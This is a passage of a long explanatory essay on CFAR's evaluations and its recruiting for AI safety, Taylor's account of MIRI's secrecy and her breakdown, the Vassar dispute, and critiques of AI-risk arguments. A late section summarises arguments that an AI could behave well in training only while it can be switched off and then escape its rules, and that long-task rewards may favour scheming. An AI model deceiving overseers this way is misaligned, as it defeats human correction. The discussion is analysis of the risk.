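The puzzle was one of the few direct tests of reasoning. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Half the participants got the puzzle before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so nobody saw it twice. With groups that small, a gap of nine points would turn up about three times in ten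 even if the workshop did nothing. Keys also tested for three common biases, including a mismatch between people's confidence and their accuracy. He couldn't detect any of the three in his sample, so he couldn't tell whether the workshop had reduced them.

The study therefore doesn't show whether CFAR improved people's reasoning. Keys hadn't made the accuracy of their beliefs a focus of the study.

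He considered other explanations for the gains he found. He advised readers to put less weight on the result about planning for obstacles, because the workshop taught that such planning is a good idea and participants may simply have learned which answer sounded best. He also checked whether disappointed participants had skipped the second survey. After he followed up with non-respondents from the last two workshops, 88 per cent of the participants in those workshops had answered, and their average gain was the same as everyone else's. People who answered after a longer gap hadn't improved more, which suggests that the gains didn't just come from people maturing over time.

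Keys's weakest check was on whether people sign up at a low point in their lives. Someone who books a workshop because her life feels stuck will often feel less stuck a year later anyway, and feeling less stuck was one of the clearer gains. Keys asked his colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Five replied, leaning very slightly towards a high point, and all five stressed that they were guessing. He was also surveying participants' friends, who would be better judges of whether someone had changed, and planned to publish those results separately.

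CFAR's 2017 impact report looked at how much good former participants were doing by the standards of effective altruism. In *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a reader asked why CFAR had moved away from the 2015 measures. CFAR's researcher answered that it still collected them but needed several years of data, because a single workshop had too few participants. By 2019 CFAR was citing the number of people MIRI had hired after they attended CFAR's programmes. These figures are relevant to a donor who cares about AI risk. But someone can change career because she reasoned well or because she admired the people she met at a workshop, and counting career changes doesn't distinguish the two.

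CFAR did try to make room for research. Around the end of 2015, it hired two people and divided its staff into an operations team and a team for developing its methods. A staff member who worked there full time from 2014 to 2016 recalled that colleagues had predicted they would have time for research once workshops ran smoothly. He said the workshops did run more smoothly, but CFAR used the time to run more of them.

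Ten years after the study, CFAR still doesn't know how its workshops work. *CFAR's todo list re: our workshops* calls this problem "unsolved" and says that even former guests find it hard to describe what changed them. Some staff suspected that the old techniques helped people have quick insights but made it harder for them to exercise, study a textbook for months or work steadily at a job. Two readers replied that they had exercised more, or kept it up more easily, with CFAR's help. CFAR also hopes to teach more about forming accurate beliefs, which many people would expect a centre for rationality to have been doing already.

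Salamon does think that CFAR graduates have a recognisable skill in getting around obstacles. For example, if the lawnmower is broken and the shops are closed, most people conclude that they can't mow the lawn, whereas a CFAR graduate might phone a gardener and offer to rent one. She and a colleague noticed this skill in people they had taught, sometimes years later. But they knew who had attended, which could have biased their judgement, and resourceful people may be more likely to sign up.

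### What CFAR said about AI, and when

Until late 2016, CFAR presented itself as neutral between causes. Keys described its long-term aim as building a community of competent, clear-thinking people who wanted to do good and could solve important problems. A guest could not have learned from that description that AI risk came first.

*CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) announced in early December that CFAR would now direct its work partly towards AI safety. The people it hoped to serve included effective altruists choosing careers and "rationality geeks" who wanted to think well about confusing subjects. CFAR promised "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures how accurate someone's probabilities are, so CFAR was promising to make people's beliefs more accurate rather than to spread a message. Its own study a year earlier had been unable to show that it could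 make people's beliefs more accurate.

The announcement confused people. CFAR published a new mission statement the same month, and one reader found it "extremely jargon-heavy". Salamon suggested the wording "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" but said she hadn't worked out how to put it clearly, in a discussion reproduced in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016).

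Some small donors stopped giving. One argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who worried about AI, they would be tempted to teach only the ways of thinking that led to that worry. A defender replied that CFAR had always looked for people who might solve the world's problems and was only narrowing that aim, though he conceded that CFAR might not have publicised the older aim well.

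The donor's objection is good because CFAR had no reliable measure of reasoning. If it had shown that participants' beliefs became more accurate, it could have argued that many of them took up AI work because they were thinking better. Without that evidence, nobody could tell whether participants had come to share the staff's opinion through reasoning or through socializing with them.

By 2019 CFAR was open about recruitment. Its website carried the motto "Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future" (CFAR, 2019). *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019) offered to explain why CFAR did "a lot of recruiting/education for AI alignment research", and whether it should choose a less general name. Its staff had spent about half of their workshop days in the previous year on programmes for possible alignment researchers, run jointly with MIRI. The ordinary workshops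 partly served the work on AI too. Effective altruists often asked why CFAR bothered with them, and it answered that it needed to try its techniques on many kinds of people, who would tell it when something was a terrible idea.

### What former staff said

When Taylor published her account of MIRI and CFAR in October 2021, readers argued about how closely the two were connected. One commenter estimated that CFAR was about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. MIRI had stopped supporting the joint workshops when it ended the research projects it was recruiting for.

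A former staff member said that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort had nothing to do with finding people for MIRI, although it ran a summer programme for that purpose and "kept its eyes out" for promising guests at its regular workshops. From 2018, he said, staff developed workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which eventually became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. A former instructor later recalled that some colleagues had joined because they thought working there was the best way to reduce the danger from AI. She hadn't joined for that reason, and told people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain".

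Others disagreed about who ran CFAR. A guest instructor from 2014 and 2015 thought it kept information separate so nobody could see who really made decisions, though he remembered few details. The staff member from 2014 to 2016 blamed an unusually bad working relationship between Salamon and one colleague, and thought someone who had mostly seen those two could easily get the wrong impression of the rest of CFAR.

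The recruitment charge is therefore largely right about 2018 to 2020, by Salamon's own account, though CFAR wasn't hiding its recruiting by then. The charge is only partly right about the earlier years, when CFAR spent less of its time recruiting and guests had less warning of it.

### Did guests know?

In 2025, Sabien wrote that he had directly observed some CFAR staff putting guests' interests second or third to agendas of their own, often without telling the guests, which could happen even if CFAR itself was open about its aims. He thought more than 95 per cent of guests had no such problem. He said he couldn't be more specific, and one reader objected that this left CFAR with an accusation it couldn't answer.

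Salamon denied it. She said she generally told people when she planned to recruit them for AI safety. Another reader pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't.

A former colleague defended the joint workshops with MIRI, which the website had openly described as recruitment. But he said they could be awkward, because instructors might spend days in deep personal conversation with a guest, trying to help, and then decide fairly quickly in a staff meeting that the guest wasn't good enough. He knew of no one CFAR had exploited or mistreated.

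Three months after her denial, Salamon wrote that she had been frightened about AI "all the time" and had judged guests too narrowly. The ones she thought worth inviting back were mostly those who might do good work on AI safety, donate, or spread the community's ideas. Guests who came to get better at making decisions were therefore also being assessed for work they might not have wanted. Her account doesn't confirm Sabien's accusation, since an instructor can have favourites without deceiving anyone.

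### Salamon's account of the mistakes

Salamon says that in 2020 she came to think too much of her work at CFAR, and of her recruiting for MIRI, consisted of getting people to agree on a shared story. She called this "narrative syncing" and wrote two essays about it in 2022, neither of which satisfied her.

She gave more specifics in December 2025. She had claimed to run CFAR in the most rational or most effective way, so whenever someone publicly suggested an improvement, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it or stop people from making such suggestions, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She also panicked when people doubted CFAR in public, because she believed that even a few critics would destroy the morale of her staff, many of whom were working more than 60 hours a week.

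This is a serious admission from someone who was often in charge of teaching people to welcome evidence against their beliefs. It also makes CFAR's lack of good evaluations more worrying, since an organisation that fears bad news has a reason not to look for it. But CFAR did publish the disappointing results from Keys's study alongside the good ones.

### The new workshops

CFAR returned gradually. It ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022. *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) describes a short trial at a summer camp. In November 2025, CFAR held its first full workshop since 2022.

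About two-thirds of the workshop material is old. The rest is meant to help guests notice what already works in their lives before they try to change it. Instructors no longer present themselves as experts whom guests should believe. For three and a half hours on the last day, guests take turns working on whatever they like while a partner follows their instructions. Similar exercises used to leave many people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one got the best ratings of the workshop.

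CFAR now says that it isn't trying to recruit people for AI safety or to persuade them about AI policy, and Salamon discourages donations from effective altruists who believe somebody has verified its results. Outsiders still know little about the workshops. A participant who wrote about the new one in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* was surprised by how little information there was online about what happens at them.

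When CFAR announced the new workshops, it asked readers what data it should collect to find out how guests were doing. A proper trial would be hard to afford. CFAR had about $129,000 at the end of 2025, enough for four months. It had lost about $28,400 on the November workshop and expected to lose roughly $130,600 on four more in 2026. A trial would also need a comparison group. Each workshop has about 25 guests, so to match a year's guests CFAR would have to turn away another hundred willing applicants.

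## Did MIRI and CFAR harm the people around them?

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. That autumn she had a psychotic breakdown, during which she believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. Four years later, she argued in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the atmosphere around the two organisations had helped cause the breakdown.

Taylor was responding to Zoe Curzi, who had just described her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area nonprofit that experimented with psychological techniques and hoped to use them to save the world. Curzi wrote that trainers did intimate psychological work on colleagues they lived with or whose funding they controlled. Some people at Leverage came to fear that others could plant harmful, even demonic, things in their minds. When someone remarked that established rationalist groups had good habits that prevented this sort of thing, Taylor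 disagreed. She thought most of what shocked people about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

She did not think the main problem was that either group was a "cult". She wrote that ordinary companies also damage their employees' mental health, and that the details matter more than the label. She had done some of her best research at MIRI, including her part in logical induction, and had met many of her friends through it. She did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

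### Secrecy at MIRI

Taylor says that in early 2017 the leaders of MIRI and CFAR began to expect human-level AI much sooner, and that MIRI became very secretive. Its researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might have to admit having one. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would connect people with similar projects.

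She had wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that if rationalists discussed the subject openly, AI would come sooner and be more dangerous. She didn't publish "The AI Timelines Scam" until two years after she left. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted AGI was near, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason.

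Taylor also recalled Salamon complaining that Vassar was making somebody at MIRI "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that the community needed to agree on who its leader was. Salamon later said she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was giving people reasons to think less of Yudkowsky but none to think more of him.

Taylor published a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, in December 2021. An infohazard is information thought to be dangerous if it spreads. She wrote that Soares, then her boss, had told her that the pieces needed to build AGI probably existed already and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She had a master's degree from Stanford, where she had studied machine learning, and thought the task was absurdly far beyond her.

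Soares replied that he hadn't meant the pieces were likely to exist already, and hadn't expected either himself or Taylor to come up with a working design. Several readers thought he was suggesting that Taylor sketch a design that was bound to fail, as an exercise to see what research was missing. Soares and Taylor may both be remembering honestly. An employee who hears a speculative remark from her boss would normally ask a colleague what he meant, but Taylor had been told not to discuss such things.

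MIRI's 2018 announcement confirms that there was a good deal of secrecy, but the details are less certain. Taylor clearly remembered hearing about one of the policies at a meeting, but acknowledged that not everyone else remembered it.

Her most persuasive complaint was that the secrecy kept people from checking whether it was justified. MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because it claimed its work might save the world. They couldn't check that claim because MIRI considered the evidence too dangerous to share, and they couldn't check whether it was dangerous for the same reason. She compared this to a black hole that took in money and information but never let out a good enough reason for its own existence. Donors who had doubts could give to another charity, but researchers had to raise theirs with the people who had made the rules.

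### Her breakdown and the other crises

Taylor's breakdown began three or four months after she left MIRI. She took a psychedelic drug, went three nights without sleep and started to hallucinate. Friends looked after her for about a week. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months.

She also had paranoid fantasies about a MIRI executive assassinating her, although she says she would have bet heavily against it happening. In the follow-up, she repeated a rumour from a Google employee that MIRI researchers had once discussed whether it might be right to kill people who were close to building dangerous AI. She had never heard such a discussion herself. The rumour may help explain her fear, but it is very weak evidence about MIRI.

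Taylor wrote that at least three other people in the immediate social circle had spent time in psychiatric institutions, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Two longtime LessWrong writers had died by suicide. She acknowledged that it was hard to hold MIRI or CFAR responsible for people who hadn't worked for them.

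She didn't say how many people belonged to the circle, so it is hard to judge whether this number of crises was unusual. Roughly three adults in 10,000 become psychotic for the first time each year. At that rate, a circle of 500 people would have about half a case in three years, so four or five would be alarming, but that many would be normal in a circle of 5,000. Her count may also include hospital stays for other reasons, and young people who take psychedelics are at higher risk wherever they work.

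Taylor thought the causes of her breakdown were visible in her delusions. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post about AI could destroy the world, and she then came to believe she could destroy it with small movements of her mind. Her job involved thinking about AI strategy, including unlikely cases in which someone builds an AI that tortures enormous numbers of people, and while she was psychotic she imagined she was creating hell.

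But people often build delusions out of whatever already fills their lives. A devout man, for example, may decide he is the devil. Her work therefore explains the content of her delusions better than it explains why she became psychotic. She had taken psychedelics and lost sleep, and either can trigger psychosis. Months of fear and isolation may well have made her more vulnerable. Her account is good evidence that she was frightened and isolated, but it can't show how much the psychedelics, lost sleep, fear and isolation each contributed.

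The two people who died had been associated with a small group, centred on a blogger known as Ziz, that split from the community because it considered CFAR corrupt. In 2019 Ziz and some associates wore masks at a CFAR event and handed out pamphlets attacking MIRI and CFAR. Police sent a SWAT team and arrested them. According to Taylor, the camp's administrators had called the police that day, though a CFAR executive had called them about the group before. The group became national news in 2025, when prosecutors charged two people linked to it with murder over the deaths that January of a landlord in Vallejo, California, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Police in Maryland arrested Ziz that February on charges that included trespassing and gun offences. Nobody has charged MIRI or CFAR in connection with the killings.

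### What former staff said

Several readers were angry about the comparison with Leverage. A friend of Curzi's thought Taylor had trivialized what Curzi went through, and complained that the post drew attention away from her just as people were beginning to talk. The post soon had more than three times as many comments as Curzi's. Another reader, who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR and had friends at Leverage, was very confident that Leverage had harmed more people, and in a different way. She pointed out that CFAR and MIRI employees were openly trying to establish what had happened, whereas the few comments from Leverage staff were attempts to protect its reputation.

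Taylor had said she didn't want to focus on which group was worse, but she wrote that Leverage seemed to have handled people's stranger beliefs better, since its members could discuss them openly while people around MIRI were told they were crazy. Curzi's friend replied that Taylor had missed the point about psychosis at Leverage, which was that people there had treated somebody's breakdown as an achievement.

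Taylor's complaints about CFAR mostly concerned "debugging", its word for helping someone work through a personal problem. She wrote that Salamon did a lot of it, that people with more power tended to debug those with less, and that she had heard of conversations at CFAR that mixed debugging with office disputes. She once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon answered that some people did have that plan but that CFAR usually accepted people who didn't want to change.

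An anonymous commenter went much further than Taylor, claiming that ordinary CFAR employees could hardly avoid being debugged and that psychedelic use had spread from the leaders to the staff. Someone who had worked there from 2016 to 2020 replied that several of these claims were false. He said he had deep personal conversations with Salamon about once every four months and could easily refuse them. The only talk of psychedelics he remembered was an instruction not to discuss them with guests and a warning from Salamon that they were destabilising. He knew of no CFAR employee who had become psychotic. But he said that early on he had been too willing to defer to Salamon, and might make big changes in his life at her suggestion without really understanding why.

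Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018, gave a more mixed answer. He hadn't noticed a culture of taking psychedelics, and his friendships outside the community had grown stronger while he was there. But he confirmed that staff had to attend sessions of "circling", in which group members discuss what they are feeling in the moment. He boycotted them for several months after CFAR added new employees to the group without preparation, until he was told that attending was part of his job. He could also believe that junior staff had found it hard to keep their thoughts private.

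Salamon accepted more of the criticism than either of them. She had agreed that CFAR was "corrupt", and a board member asked her to explain. She said nobody had embezzled money, and she guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age. But she had told different employees different stories about how their work would help save the world, then watched how they reacted so that she could tell better ones, though she hadn't said anything she believed was false. Her account is better evidence than the anonymous list because she was describing her own behaviour and it did her no credit. It shows that she manipulated her staff, but not that this made anyone ill.

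Soares, of MIRI, asked Taylor whether she minded, then answered only the passages in her post that mentioned him. In the comments reproduced in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". For example, she had written that he was unhappy about Vassar distracting his employees, but he said he had been talking about somebody else. Taylor added his corrections to her post but couldn't remember who had told her it was Vassar.

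A MIRI employee who had never worked with her objected that she kept presenting her interpretations as facts. For example, she had written that she "was coerced" into seeing herself as dangerously powerful, when readers could only tell that she had felt coerced. The criticism is fair because her account relies heavily on her interpretation of what other people meant, but it doesn't affect her reports of her own fear or the parts that former staff confirmed.

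### Alexander's comment about Vassar

Alexander thought Taylor had left out the most important person, Vassar. He wrote that she belonged to a group around Vassar, who believed that ordinary society was hopelessly corrupt and that people needed to "jailbreak" themselves from it through difficult conversations and often psychedelic drugs. He said that Vassar had been trying this on people connected with MIRI and CFAR, making them paranoid about both organisations, and that some of them had become psychotic. He thought most or perhaps all of the people in Taylor's cluster had been involved with Vassar's circle or with Ziz, whose group he considered an offshoot of it. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

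He also said he didn't dislike Vassar, who had been very kind to him, and didn't believe Vassar was harming people on purpose. His main advice was to say no if Vassar or somebody close to him offered a lot of drugs and an explanation of why the world is corrupt.

Some of the people he was describing disagreed. Davis, a friend of Vassar's, said that Vassar played no part in causing Davis's psychotic episode, and that Vassar had once recommended psychedelics to him but he refused. Davis also published a message Vassar sent him while Taylor was ill, saying, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." A second person blamed her own casual drug use and said Vassar had told her off for it. A third had been obsessed with Vassar while psychotic but had barely spoken to him. Taylor knew of two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic without talking much to Vassar or Ziz.

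Davis suggested another explanation for the pattern. Vassar had told him that he looked for friends who scored high on a personality trait called psychoticism. If people who are already prone to psychosis enjoy talking to Vassar, more of his friends will become psychotic even if he never harms them. The same could be true of MIRI if its work appeals to people who worry intensely about the end of the world.

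Taylor's evidence about Vassar was mixed. During her breakdown he suggested a medication to help her sleep, and it made her psychosis worse. She thought he might have predicted this with more careful thought, but that his suggestion was a reasonable guess at the time. Alexander had said that Vassar's friends discouraged people from seeking treatment. Taylor answered that her own friends had tried to care for her at home for a week and then decided, while in touch with Vassar, that she needed to go to hospital.

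She also found it odd that readers had mocked people at Leverage for believing that one person could plant harmful things in another's mind, when some of the same readers now believed that Vassar could drive people mad by talking to them, or even to their friends. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". He thought most people could be trusted to judge ideas for themselves, but that anyone who believes in cults already accepts that there are exceptions.

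Alexander then spoke to Vassar and updated his comment. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, in a part of the community that included some people influenced by Vassar, though he might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly started some of the ideas involved, which Vassar denied. According to a LessWrong reader's summary of a later comment, Alexander had concluded that the link was mostly correlation rather than causation and had apologised to both Vassar and Taylor.

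By then the story had changed as people repeated it. In *the speed of rumor*, the writer recalls having to explain to someone that Vassar had encouraged psychedelics at ordinary doses. The other person agreed that somebody who became psychotic had mentioned high doses but had not said that Vassar encouraged them.

### Votes and the voting experiment

Taylor's post had a karma score above 200 before Alexander commented. By the time she published her follow-up, it had fallen to 61, while his comment had reached 382. She concluded that readers thought he had discredited her. Many probably did, but others disliked the timing of the post or its treatment of Curzi, and the score doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

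The LessWrong team was already looking for a better voting system and, with Taylor's permission, tested one on the comments under her follow-up. Readers could vote once on whether they were glad to see a comment and again on whether they agreed with it. One reader demonstrated the difference by posting that Yudkowsky was awesome, hoping people would agree with the comment but vote it down. Another thought that a discussion of suicide and psychosis was the wrong place for an experiment. A team member replied that the team wanted to try something else because such discussions tended to go badly under the old system. LessWrong later adopted two-part voting for comments across the site.

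### Did Alexander answer her?

Alexander's comment was a relevant reply to one part of Taylor's argument. She had connected a cluster of breakdowns with MIRI and CFAR, so readers needed to know whether the people involved had something else in common. She had mentioned Vassar only as a collaborator who criticised the leaders. Yudkowsky wrote that if Alexander was right, Taylor had knowingly left out facts that would have changed how the whole story looked. In the discussion of her follow-up, she admitted that she wanted to protect Vassar because he was her friend, and that this had probably made her write "in a more lawyer-y fashion". She still believed he was not a main cause.

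He hardly addressed Taylor's other accusations. Even if Vassar had caused all the breakdowns, MIRI could still have stopped its researchers from comparing notes or discouraged Taylor from publishing a forecast. Much of the discussion then shifted from how MIRI and CFAR had treated people to whether Vassar was dangerous. He also offered as little proof for his accusation against Vassar as Taylor had for hers, and he later withdrew much of it.

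Taylor and Alexander also disagreed about treatment. Taylor thought that she and others would have coped better if people had been willing to discuss their strange experiences instead of calling them crazy. Alexander thought MIRI had been right not to encourage her, because psychosis is an emergency. Taylor had never claimed that demons were real, and a friend can listen to someone's fears and still call a doctor. But Alexander was right that psychosis is an emergency, and a person who has stopped sleeping and believes she is destroying the world needs medical help even if her friends discuss it with her kindly.

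In her follow-up, Taylor could think of only one good example of MIRI's leaders trying to protect her mental health from the strain of secrecy. They referred her to Salamon, who could teach her how to keep secrets without suffering for it. She didn't go, because she didn't trust Salamon to put helping her ahead of loyalty to the other leaders. MIRI could have offered her a counsellor from outside the community, bound by professional confidentiality. She could then have said how frightened she was without revealing anything about how to build AI.

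## Which concerns about AI alignment survive the critiques?

Someone who has read about MIRI's failed research, CFAR's recruiting and Taylor's breakdown might decide to stop worrying about AI altogether. Whether that makes sense depends on why she was worried. The usual case for supporting MIRI and its allies combines six claims:

- People can build AI that is far more capable than they are.
- Its goals need not be good for people.
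- Giving it good goals, or keeping it correctable, is hard.
- It may arrive soon.
- Research like MIRI's helps.
- MIRI, Open Philanthropy and similar organisations deserve money, and deserve to be believed when outsiders can't check.

The table sorts the critiques by the claims they attack. Three are mainly about AI. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) argues that a company founded to reduce the danger from AI had increased it. Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) makes a similar charge against the whole movement. The third is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that hopes to automate most jobs.

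| Critique | Very capable AI is possible | Its goals may be bad for people | Alignment is hard | It may come soon | MIRI-style research helps | The organisations deserve money and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Accepts | Accepts | Attacks in part | Leaves alone | Attacks | Attacks |
| Constantin on honesty | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Attacks |
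| Hoffman on charity and trust | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Attacks |
| Hoffman on OpenAI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Doubts | Accepts | Attacks, except for MIRI |
| Taylor on timelines | Accepts | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Attacks | Leaves alone | Attacks |
| Taylor on working at MIRI | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Doubts | Leaves alone | Attacks |
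| Critics of CFAR | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Attacks |
| Landau-Taylor | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Attacks | Leaves alone | Attacks |
| Mechanize's founders | Accepts | Attacks | Attacks | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |

Nearly every critic attacks the organisations, but only the Mechanize founders plainly reject the argument that a very capable AI could have bad goals that are hard to fix. In 2012, Karnofsky hoped people could avoid much of the difficulty by building tools instead of agents.

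### When the source matters

Suppose a plumber with a record of overcharging tells a customer that her kitchen pipe is leaking. If the floor is wet, she doesn't have to rely on his word. But if he says he has seen a second leak inside the wall, his word is all she has, so his record matters a great deal.

Anyone can read the argument about an AI's goals and look for mistakes, however MIRI spends its money. Private reasons for expecting AI soon have to be taken on trust. Suppose a donor thinks, from published evidence, that there is a 15 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, and raises this to 40 per cent because an organisation she trusts says it knows more. If she stops trusting the organisation, she should go back to about 15 per cent rather than zero, because the published evidence hasn't changed.

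Distrust should also have some effect on how readers weigh the public argument. People who already believed in the danger wrote much of the literature and chose its examples, so a reader who has seen only their side should look for the best objections before deciding. She should also not count thirty researchers as thirty independent opinions if they are all worried because they read the same book.

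Being right about one claim is also limited evidence for another. In the EA Forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter who had once considered a forecast of AGI by 2047 "ludicrously optimistic" conceded that the AI safety community had been right about progress, but called it "a different debate" whether the community had done much about the risk. Being right about progress doesn't settle how large the risk is either, because test scores can confirm a forecast of a system's abilities without showing what it would do with more power.

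People can also accept the argument without accepting everything its supporters ask for. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supported the growth of AI safety research. But he wanted people to examine the field's classic arguments much more closely before he would advise anyone to leave another good career for it.

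### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had mistakenly judged the argument by its source.

He first heard about the danger from AI in 2007, from people such as Vassar. He agreed at once that extremely powerful AI seemed possible, that it could transform society and that nobody had a particular reason to assume it would be friendly. But he didn't feel qualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and many people he spoke to found them silly. He concluded that experts probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to publish them. This was easier to believe because MIRI's staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well before anyone else.

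By 2012 he thought his distinction between tools and agents was the missing counterargument. Friends in technical jobs found it intuitive, and MIRI's supporters couldn't explain to his satisfaction why anyone would build agents.

After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in MIRI's questions, or didn't want to look unserious by discussing them, but they didn't seem to have reasons for dismissing the danger. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same argument as MIRI, only more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem. The published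 criticisms didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none he saw from AI researchers used his point about tools.

A conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist. He decided that no academic field covered the subject, so there were no experts whose silence he could treat as evidence. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats the ones that earn rewards. It seemed to make agents easier to build than he had assumed, and it made their reasoning harder to inspect.

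This is a good correction, because the silence of experts counts against an idea only if they have thought about it. But their silence doesn't show that the idea is right either, so Karnofsky still had to judge the argument himself. He had also become friendlier with the people making it. One lesson he drew was to give more weight to arguments that get attention from effective altruists. Hoffman would object that this replaces one kind of deference with another, and a newcomer can reach Karnofsky's conclusion about AI without it.

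### Taylor on why alignment is hard

Taylor's view is useful evidence because she still thinks alignment is a hard problem, even though she left MIRI and distrusted its leaders. At the end of 2023 she published her own version of the argument that alignment is hard, which draws mainly on Yudkowsky's thinking.

She begins by assuming that what people want depends partly on how they evolved, so a machine with a different history wouldn't automatically have the same goals. She then argues that difficult jobs require planning. A program can multiply large numbers without predicting what happens next, but one that explores space has to predict the consequences of its actions over many years and choose between them. Such a system becomes dangerous if it is extremely good at pursuing a goal that leaves out something people need. For example, a factory that produced as many paperclips as possible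 would eventually use up the places where people live.

An AI system could behave well during training and still be misaligned, because a system with its own long-term goals would have reason to obey for as long as people could switch it off. Taylor compares such a system to people who escape the rules others set for them, for example by gaining influence over an employer or overthrowing a government. When people escape, the result at least tends to reflect what some humans want, whereas an AI that escaped its rules would pursue its own goals.

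She also thinks it is hard to give a machine a goal that matches what a person wants. If Alice wants good food in her stomach and Bob copies her goal, he will fill his own stomach. He has to translate it into something like "Alice should eat well". The problem gets worse when the machine's picture of the world contains different things from the person's.

Several readers thought Taylor had overstated the difficulty of the problem. One argued that language models already understand human values well, since people have written so much about them, so engineers only need to make a model act on what it knows. Taylor answered that a machine can know what people want without caring. She also thought a system trained to win approval would learn what people say about their values rather than what they want. Another reader expected developers to avoid the problem for a while by building AI that follows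 instructions and asks when it is unsure. Taylor had considered machines like that, but thought researchers hadn't yet worked out how to specify them and that the precautions would make them less competitive.

Taylor marked several of these steps as speculative, and she wasn't very worried about the AI of the time. She thought training a language model to predict the next word would discourage long-term scheming, because that training doesn't reward the model for sacrificing accuracy now to make later words easier to predict. This argument is weaker today, since developers also reward models for completing long tasks. She was most hopeful about making people more intelligent, by genetic enhancement or by copying brains into computers, because enhanced people would probably keep roughly human values.

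### Do goals change as intelligence grows?

Taylor later rejected one of the ideas behind MIRI's research. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's stronger version says that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor argues against both the stronger version and the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same goals. She thinks intelligence changes goals without fully determining them.

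One of her arguments comes from the mathematics of decisions. In the standard theory, an agent choosing an action *a* multiplies the probability of each possible world, *P(w)*, by the value of the result in that world, *U(a, w)*, and adds up the products:

Expected value of *a* = Σ *P(w)* × *U(a, w)*

An agent's choice depends only on the product of how likely it thinks each outcome is and how much it cares about that outcome. Suppose a homeowner pays $15 to insure against a flood. She may think there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood that would cost her $200, or a 20 per cent chance of one that would cost her $100. Her expected loss is $20 either way, so she buys the insurance, and a neighbour watching her can't separate her beliefs from what she cares about. Everyone accepts that an agent's beliefs change as it gets smarter. If nobody can cleanly separate beliefs from goals, Taylor sees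 little reason to expect the goals to stay fixed.

She admits this isn't her best argument. It shows that the neighbour can't separate the two by watching, but an engineer might still build a machine that stores them separately. Her argument about concepts is better. A goal has to refer to something, and a mind that learns more may stop dividing the world up in the old way. After studying physics, a person who has always valued free will may be unsure what she was valuing. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have to decide what counts as a paperclip after its understanding of matter changed, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory rule for doing this.

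If Taylor is right, MIRI's old hope of specifying human values once and protecting them forever looks less realistic. But the worry about bad goals survives. Taylor says her view doesn't mean a superintelligent machine would be morally good. Wei Dai commented that as long as different superintelligences could end up with different values, alignment "seems as important as ever".

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor and denies that a clever machine would keep a stupid goal, such as making paperclips, after reflecting on it. But it accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values. A machine could abandon paperclips for a far more sophisticated goal that still had no place for people.

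### Did the warnings start the race?

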